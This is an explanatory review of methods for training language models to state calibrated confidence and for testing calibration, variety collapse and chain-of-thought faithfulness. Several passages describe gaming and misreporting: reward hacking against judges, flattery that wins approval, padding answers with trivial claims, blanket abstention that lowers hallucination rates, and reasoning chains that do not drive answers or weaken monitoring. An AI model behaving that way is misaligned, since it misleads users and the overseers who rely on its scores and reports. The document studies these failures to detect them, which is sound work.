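Suppose a model gives a right answer with 95 per cent confidence half the time and a wrong answer with 85 per cent confidence the other half. Its average confidence is 90 per cent, but its accuracy is 50 per cent. Training for calibration should lower the average confidence, and it can do this by making the wrong answer more common. Training for accuracy instead makes the right answer more common, which raises average confidence.

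The conflict is narrower than this suggests. If the right answer rises to 60 per cent of responses, average confidence increases by one point and accuracy by ten, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 31. The proof omits this effect because it holds accuracy fixed when calculating the update for calibration. It also concerns the direction of a single update, so it doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' theorem about the best final policy.

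A simpler reason to separate the two goals is that RLCR gives each response a single reward, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token. A correct answer receives a reward of 0.99 if the model states 90 per cent confidence, but only 0.51 if it states 30 per cent. Equally good reasoning therefore gets less reinforcement when the model states a low confidence after it.

Decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), the paper's method, gives one advantage to the reasoning and answer tokens and another to the tokens that state the confidence. The first is the usual advantage for a correct answer. The second depends on how far the stated confidence is from a target, which is a weighted average of the response's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and the share of correct responses in its group. If six of eight responses are correct and the weights are equal, the target is 87.5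 per cent for a correct response and 37.5 per cent for a wrong one.

The table gives average results for Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks, using stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO with right answers only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate advantages | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The last row is the best evidence for separation, because removing the separation lowered accuracy and doubled the calibration error. The evidence against RLCR is less clear. The GRPO model's accuracy was 60.4 per cent when it didn't have to state a confidence, so RLCR's loss is either 0.9 or 3.9 points, depending on which GRPO result it is compared with. The loss was larger on one set of programming problems, where RLCR scored 26.7 per cent, DCPO 31.4 and GRPO 32.0. Damani and colleagues found almost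 no loss in their experiments, so the trade-off probably varies with the task and the training setup.

DCPO's confidence reward uses the absolute distance from the target, which Tan and colleagues point out is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model is right 75 per cent of the time on a problem but can't tell which of its responses are right. With the equal mix above, the target is 87.5 per cent three times out of four. The model minimises the average distance by always stating 87.5 per cent, so the reward favours some overconfidence in this case. DCPO's good results suggest that the model could often tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and its AUC of 0.86 to 0.95 on three of the benchmarks supports this.

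### Training the model's own probabilities

A model can also learn to be less sure of its wrong answers without stating a number. Wang and colleagues' alternative to GRPO for mathematics, calibration-aware policy optimization (CAPO), does this by comparing each right response with each wrong response to the same problem. It gives the pair a weight of

1 / (1 + exp(g/τ))

The gap g is the right response's average log-probability per token minus the other response's, and τ controls how sharply the weight changes with g. With τ = 0.5, the value used for the larger model, the weight is 0.27 when g is 0.5 and 0.73 when g is −0.5. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs in which the model assigns the right response a lower average log-probability than the other response.

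The better ranking had practical uses. When the researchers discarded each model's least confident answers, a larger share of the remaining answers was correct with CAPO than with GRPO. They also used confidence to choose among several sampled answers to each AIME 2024 and 2025 problem. The larger model scored 38.3 per cent with CAPO and 33.3 per cent with GRPO, a difference of about three problems out of 60.

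*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) shows how a proper scoring rule can backfire when developers use it to score a model's own probabilities. Suppose a model chooses among three options with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the first is right. If the developer rewards each sampled choice with 1 minus the Brier score of its probability, the right option earns 0.84, less than the wrong ones, which earn 0.91 and 0.99.

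The wrong option that the model considers least likely gets the highest reward, because the model rightly gave it a low probability, but reinforcement learning then makes the model choose that option more often. In one of Yuan's runs, accuracy on questions with an ordered scale of answers fell from 63.6 to 11.1 per cent. Yuan avoided this collapse by using the score as an ordinary training loss, which adjusts the probability directly instead of rewarding the choice. RLCR avoids it by scoring a confidence that the model states as a number, separate from its probability of choosing the answer.

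### Abstention as a third outcome

Some rewards score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions differently, as in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025). If these earn 1, −1 and 0 respectively, a guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so guessing is better than abstaining only when p is above 50 per cent.

A developer can change this threshold by changing the penalty. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent and 3 points for 75 per cent. Kalai and colleagues proposed this scoring to discourage guessing.

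Tan and colleagues connect such penalties to confidence rewards. Imagine an exam that draws a new threshold t at random for each question, with low thresholds more likely than high ones (a density of 2(1 − t)). The model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds the threshold. For a right answer with 70 per cent confidence, its average score is

∫₀^0.7 2(1 − t) dt = 0.91

For a wrong answer with the same confidence, the average is −0.49. These averages equal RLCR's rewards. RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold at once, rather than for the single threshold set by a three-way reward. A quiz app could show any answer with confidence above 30 per cent, and a hospital could use the same model but hide answers below 95 per cent. A three-way reward has the advantage of teaching the model when to decline, so the user doesn't have to interpret a number.

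The two approaches can also differ on questions that have no answer. If someone asks how much medicine to give a dog without mentioning its weight, the model could say "There isn't enough information" with 100 per cent confidence, or guess a dose with almost no confidence. Under RLCR, the first response earns 1 if the answer key counts it as right and −1 if it doesn't, while the second earns about 0 either way. Tan and colleagues leave open which response developers should encourage.

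### Confidence in individual claims

All of these rewards require someone to decide whether an answer is right. A whole essay can't be judged simply right or wrong, but a reader can often check its individual claims. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues in which the model gives a confidence for each sentence. The model earns a log score based on that confidence and on whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct.

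Training on the log score alone could produce well-calibrated but unhelpful answers, because the model chooses which claims to make. Suppose a patient asks about the side effects of a new drug. A useful sentence with an 80 per cent chance of being true earns −0.50 on average, while "Some drugs have side effects", stated with certainty, earns 0. A deliberately false sentence stated with zero confidence also earns 0.

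With RLCR's bonus, the model would no longer have a reason to write false sentences, but it would still have a reason to write obvious ones. If the developer adds up the rewards for each sentence, ten obvious sentences earn 10, so the model has a reason to pad its answer. If the developer averages them, a useful sentence with an 80 per cent chance of being true earns 0.64 on average and lowers the score of an otherwise certain answer, so the model has a reason to leave it out. A separate reward has to measure whether the answer is useful, and it will usually come from a preference model or a judge and share their usual biases.

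### Questions that resolve later

Forecasts are easier to score because their outcomes eventually become known, such as whether a bridge opened on time. The question also fixes the event to be predicted, so the model can't choose an easier one. A proper scoring rule is therefore enough, and even the log score needs no bonus for accuracy. Bereket and Leskovec showed that the training algorithm can still harm calibration when the scoring rule is sound. Damani and colleagues dropped GRPO's division, an idea they took from *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a forecasting paper by Turtel and colleagues.

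Everyday use of a model also produces delayed outcomes, such as whether a customer reopens a support ticket. A company usually learns only whether the model's choice worked, not which choice would have been best. Yuan simulated this feedback by training small models to sort 5,000 banking queries by topic. Yuan applied a proper scoring rule to every choice, so failures lowered the model's confidence, whereas a common practice is to train only on the choices that turned out well.

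This raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and lowered ECE by 0.053. Among answers with at least 95 per cent confidence, 98.6 per cent were right, compared with 94.2 per cent for the model trained only on successes. The more cautious model reached that level of confidence on 74 per cent of queries, and the other model on 92 per cent. The outcomes in this experiment came from known labels, but real customers may leave a ticket closed because they have given up. A model trained on such records would learn to predict whether a ticket stays closed rather than whether the problem was solved.

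### Judges that report probabilities

Another approach is to calibrate the judge. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) ask a judge model a question such as "Is the final answer correct?" and use the probability it gives as the reward. Both work for FuturixAI, which built the judge, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

The researchers ran the judge twice on each question, with the options in opposite orders, and averaged the two probabilities to remove any preference for the first or last option. They then rescaled the result using two parameters fitted on 1,024 labelled responses from other models. In the main experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on mathematics problems, changing only the reward. The ordinary judge used the same underlying model and the same adjustment, but its probabilities were next-token probabilities. ECE here is the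 calibration error of the judge's probabilities on the responses written during training.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | Judge's ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

The small effect of the random reward suggests that the judge's scores caused most of the gain. But the difference between the two judges was within the margin of error, as Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge, and each reward had only one training run. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a better-calibrated judge trains a better model. In 57 per cent of the groups, the responses were all correct or all incorrect, so many of the updates couldn't have shown a difference.

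The judge was less reliable on hard problems. In a second experiment, on problems that the model mostly failed, the judge gave the responses an average probability of 28 per cent of being right, although only 17 per cent were. Training with the judge raised accuracy on MATH500 to 74.1 per cent, compared with 75.3 per cent for training with the answer key, a gap that was also within the margin of error. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the two numbers on about a hundred hard problems.

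They found no sign of reward hacking in 100 steps. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly short, since several of the planted biases in the rubric experiments needed more than 100 steps to take hold.

A calibrated judge doesn't make the trained model calibrated, because the reward still doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. A developer could replace c in RLCR's formula with the judge's probability, but the model would then learn to state the judge's average probability. On the hard problems, it would learn to state 28 per cent confidence when its actual accuracy was 17 per cent.

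Such a judge is attractive mainly because it could work where there is no answer key, but the training experiments used only mathematics, where the researchers could check its probabilities. On two benchmarks of preferences between responses, an ordinary reward model calibrated with the same number of labels did better than FuturixAI's judge, with Brier scores of 0.079 and 0.153 compared with 0.160 and 0.214.

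For a wedding toast, a developer would first have to choose an event for the probability to describe, such as most guests preferring this toast to another. A judge could be well calibrated about that event, and people could check this by asking guests. But the judge's probability would measure how likely the toast is to win approval, so training a model on it would still reward flattery if it wins approval.

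## Tests for calibration and collapse in open-ended work

A medical chatbot that gets 40 of 100 questions wrong has the same accuracy as one that replies "I don't know" to the same 40, although only the first will mislead a patient.

A high average judge score can hide several problems, each of which takes a separate test to find. A chatbot might average 8 out of 10 while giving everyone who asks for a business name the same one, writing reasoning that has no effect on its replies, or gaining points from headings that the judge happens to like.

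### Answering only above a threshold

A penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer can discourage guessing in tests as well as in training. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each test question and telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (their text misprints it as 2). A guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should decline to answer. With an 80 per cent chance, the average is 0.2, so the model should answer. At t = 0 there is no penalty, and the score is ordinary accuracy.

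Several national exams penalise wrong answers in a similar way, including entrance exams in India and earlier versions of the American SAT. Most earlier work on hallucination also used penalties but didn't tell the model about them. The ranking of models then depends on the size of an undisclosed penalty, because a light one favours models that answer when unsure and a heavy one favours models that abstain. When the instructions state the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by changing how often it answers.

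A tester can therefore put the same questions to a model at several thresholds. Here are invented results for two models on 100 questions.

| Threshold | First model: right / wrong / declined | Score | Second model: right / wrong / declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 / 40 / 0 | 60 | 60 / 40 / 0 | 60 |
| 50% | 55 / 15 / 30 | 40 | 60 / 40 / 0 | 20 |
| 90% | 39 / 1 / 60 | 30 | 60 / 40 / 0 | −300 |

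The second model does not follow the instruction, and its ordinary accuracy does not reveal this. Kalai and colleagues call the first model's behaviour "behavioural calibration". The test can be run without stated confidence or token probabilities.

If developers trained a model on this test at only one threshold t, it could learn which topics to decline without learning to respond to t. Testers would need to use thresholds and subjects that the training didn't include.

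### Where current models stand

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark launched in October 2026, tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to threshold scoring at 50 per cent. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, though Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent.

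The published figures are enough to calculate how often two of these models were wrong. The last column below gives these two models' scores recalculated with the penalty for a 75 per cent threshold.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | about 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about 2 |

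Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but it also gives wrong answers more than four times as often. Which model is better depends on how harmful a mistake is. The last column is only a rough guide, because either model might have declined more questions if its instructions had mentioned the heavier penalty.

The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4 per cent, but it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly, or its net score would have been in the top three. In September 2026, on an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, 1 per cent. A model can easily lower this rate by declining almost every question, so the rate is a poor training target.

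The net score is harder to game, but it can still be gamed. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, all but three of the models were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly. A program that printed "I don't know" every time would have scored 0 and beaten nearly all of them. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' list, 57 per cent, but its net score was 20, so it answered about 37 per cent of the questions wrongly. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores can't be compared with these.

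Some developers publish similar tests. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes tests of factual questions, factual honesty in several languages, and questions with false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for ECLeKTic, which tests whether a model can recall facts in one language that it learned in another. Mythos Preview answered 12.1 per cent of the questions wrongly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2 per cent.

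Newer models don't always do better. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 when it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score fell slightly. Accuracy alone would have shown an improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

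These tests measure abstention and honesty, not whether answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in nine developers' reports, though they call their review illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases. The review also predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Their September 2026 paper attributes the missing figures to convention. Measuring calibration requires only a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, and most benchmarks in use already supply both. They want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat missing calibration results as a flaw in the method.

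Academic experiments on small models provide most of the published measurements of lost variety, unused reasoning and the gap between a training judge and an independent one. Developers' reports on their largest models provide far fewer.

### Checking stated confidence

A tester can check a model's stated confidence by collecting an answer and a probability for each question, grading the answers, and comparing the probabilities with the results. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary, but training on ECE alone would reward a model for giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

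ECE also depends on how the tester groups the answers. For example, a model might give ten answers with 60 per cent confidence, all of them right, and ten with 100 per cent confidence, six of them right. If the tester puts all 20 in one group, mean confidence and accuracy are both 80 per cent, so ECE is 0. If the tester groups them by confidence level, confidence and accuracy differ by 40 percentage points in each group, so ECE is 0.4.

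Small samples cause the opposite error. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, ten answers given with 50 per cent confidence will seldom include exactly five correct ones, and the gap between confidence and accuracy for that group will average about 0.12 by chance. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore look worse than a poorly calibrated one tested on more questions.

A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score doesn't depend on how answers are grouped. In the example with 20 answers, the model's Brier score is 0.28, while stating 80 per cent every time would have scored 0.16 (lower is better). The model's confidence was worse than useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. This comparison with a constant forecast is worth publishing next to ECE. Accuracy is worth publishing too, because the Brier score alone can favour deliberately wrong answers.

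Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's stated confidence changes with the wording of the request. A test that uses only one prompt therefore partly measures the effect of that prompt's wording. They also warn that measuring calibration only on final answers can miss confident mistakes in the chain of thought. When several agents work in sequence, an early mistake of this kind passes into every later step.

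### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Marking a whole biography right or wrong discards most of the information about its accuracy. A biography with 20 independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true, will be free of errors only 36 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, but add that considering the number of falsehoods would be natural for long answers.

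There is no standard test for long answers yet, but one that checks individual claims could work as follows:

1. Split the answer into separate factual claims.
2. Check each claim against reliable sources.
3. Get a confidence for each claim, either by asking the model for a number or by generating the answer several times and counting how often the claim recurs.
4. Calculate the Brier score and ECE over the claims.

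Suppose an article about a footbridge makes four claims, with confidences of 95, 90, 90 and 60 per cent, and the third is false. The Brier score is 0.25. Giving all four claims 75 per cent would have produced a better score, 0.19, so these confidences are a poor guide to which claim to check.

Counting how often a claim recurs across a model's answers works poorly once training has narrowed those answers. The claims within one answer are also related. For example, an article about the wrong bridge gets the date, length and architect wrong together. A hundred claims from five articles are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred claims from a hundred articles.

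If claim-level calibration became a training target, a model could fill its answers with obvious statements. Testers can counter this by listing in advance the facts a good answer should contain and reporting how many appear. They could also ask for an article that includes only claims the model is at least 90 per cent sure of. The share of true claims should rise, and dubious claims should disappear first.

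### Counting different ideas

Testers measure variety by choosing prompts with many good answers and sampling many responses to each prompt, as Jiang and colleagues did. Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of that study shows that an average similarity score needs a baseline, such as the score for human answers or for the same model before reinforcement learning.

Another method is to sort the responses by idea and calculate an effective number of ideas, e^H, where H is the entropy of the groups' shares of the responses, using natural logarithms. Ten equally common metaphors for time give 10. If eight of ten responses compare time to a river, one to a weaver and one to a thief, the effective number is only 1.9. A sharp drop from an earlier version of the model, on the same prompts and with the same sampling settings, is a sign of narrowing.

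The count of distinct ideas should include only those that pass a quality check, because nonsense can also be highly varied. Even then, a model trained to lower its similarity scores could change the format and vocabulary while repeating the same idea, and one trained to raise the count could produce weak ideas that pass the check. People should therefore read some of the responses before concluding that variety has improved.

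On problems with definite answers, testers can plot the share of problems solved at least once against the number of attempts. Tu and colleagues call this a saturation curve and prefer it to a single score. For example, a base model might have a 20 per cent chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while a trained model solves half the problems 90 per cent of the time and never solves the rest. The trained model would solve more problems with one attempt (45 per cent against 20), but the base model would solve more with 16 (97 per cent against 50).

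Lucky guesses can inflate the right-hand end of such a curve. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses will include the right answer 99 per cent of the time. A stricter measure counts an attempt only if the answer is right and the chain of thought is valid. Tu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning often looks more beneficial by this measure, but they caution that a valid chain may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

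### Changing the chain of thought

A tester can check whether a model uses its written reasoning by altering that reasoning, having the model answer from the altered version, and counting how often the answer changes.

| Change | Result if the model relies on the chain | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the chain | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Stop the chain early | The answer is often different | The answer is already settled |
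| Swap in a chain from another problem | The answer is often wrong | The answer is still right |
| Change one important fact | The answer changes to match | The answer stays the same |

For example, an agent handling a return might write that the customer bought a jacket 40 days ago, too late for a refund but in time for store credit. The tester changes "40" to "20" in the reasoning but doesn't change the page that shows the purchase date. An agent that relies on its reasoning should now offer a refund. If it still opens the credit form, it probably took the date from the page. But if it writes that the page shows 40 days and corrects itself, it has read its reasoning and checked it, which is better than either of the other outcomes. A simple count of changed answers would miss this correction, because the agent still offers store credit.

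Deleting text from a chain can also lower accuracy just because the model isn't used to continuing from damaged text, a problem Jose encountered when testing DeepSeek-R1. Deleting filler can serve as a control. If accuracy is 80 per cent with the full chain, 77 per cent with some filler deleted, and 50 per cent with the same amount of calculation deleted, then about 27 points of the loss depend on what the calculation contained. If accuracy doesn't fall at all, the problems may have been too easy to need a chain.

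In the matching test from RAGEN-2, a result close to chance is a sign of template collapse. The test requires no editing, but a model could pass it by copying details from the prompt.

Editing tests would also be risky as a training target, because rewarding a model for changing its answer whenever its chain changed would teach it to follow planted mistakes. Reading the chains has limits too, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that Astra's chains are less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

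### Judges kept out of training

To test for reward hacking, a developer can have independent judges grade the model's responses at regular intervals, as in the rubric experiments, and keep their scores out of training. The developer then looks for independent scores that level off or fall while the training judge's score keeps rising. Some of the independent judges should work without the rubric, because Mahmoud and colleagues' panel reversed its preference when it judged without one. Including questions with no valid answer, like those in *ImpossibleRubrics*, is also useful.

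Judge models can share the same biases, so people should also compare responses from the current model and the starting model without knowing which is which. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a 55 per cent preference for the current model could easily be chance. With 400, the margin is about 5 points.

Tu and colleagues recommend testing the judge itself. Testers can reword its instructions, change the format or order of the options, and submit trick responses, such as a single token. If the judge's scores move as much under these changes as they did during training, the training gain means little. Tu and colleagues also recommend reporting how much the scores move and how often different judges agree.

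OpenAI applied the same principle in its safety testing. For its fixed tests of whether users can trick Astra into giving harmful help, it took half the prompts from an attacker model it hadn't used to generate training data. A model that had only learned to recognise the training attacker's style should do worse on those prompts.

A held-out judge gradually stops being independent if developers keep using it to make decisions. Suppose 20 saved copies of a model are equally good, and the judge's average score for each has random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring copy will score about 1.9 points above its true quality. A developer who stops training when calibration gets worse, as Tu and colleagues suggest, shouldn't publish the calibration figure used for that decision as the final result. The final report needs judges, people and questions that played no part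 in earlier choices.

### Equal attempts and leaked questions

A comparison between two models is unfair if one gets more attempts. Tu and colleagues retested published mathematics models with the same sampling limits and the same checker. They averaged each model's scores over 32 single attempts at each problem. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, Open-RS3-1.5B fell from a reported 46.7 per cent to 30.9, and STILL-3-1.5B from 39.3 to 31.5. DAPO-Qwen-32B rose slightly, from 50.0 to 51.6.

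They attribute part of such gaps to scores from multiple samples, such as STILL-3's average over 64 attempts. That can't explain STILL-3's gap, because the average of 64 single attempts has the same expected value as one attempt. Different prompts or sampling settings are more likely causes. Changing the random seed and sampling settings can move scores on these small test sets by 3 to 5 points. They recommend at least three runs with confidence intervals.

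Leaked test questions distort calibration as well as accuracy, because a model that has memorised an answer is both confident and right. To look for leaks, Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80 per cent of each problem and had them complete the problem and answer it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 58.0 per cent right on MATH-500 and 52.5 per cent on AMC 2023, but none on the newer AIME 2025. A small Llama model got 2.8 per cent or less on all three. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the Qwen models had no consistent advantage.

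They conclude that the older mathematics problems were in Qwen's training data. This is probably right, although the AIME problems are also harder, so their newness doesn't fully explain the zero. The test would stop being useful if developers trained models not to complete partial questions, so newly written problems are a stronger safeguard.

Comparing scores on public and private questions is another way to check whether models have memorised a test. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience v1.1, it made this comparison for 86 models. Public scores were on average only 0.2 points lower than private ones, so there was no general sign that models had memorised the public set. Anthropic corrected Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after checking for leaked solutions.
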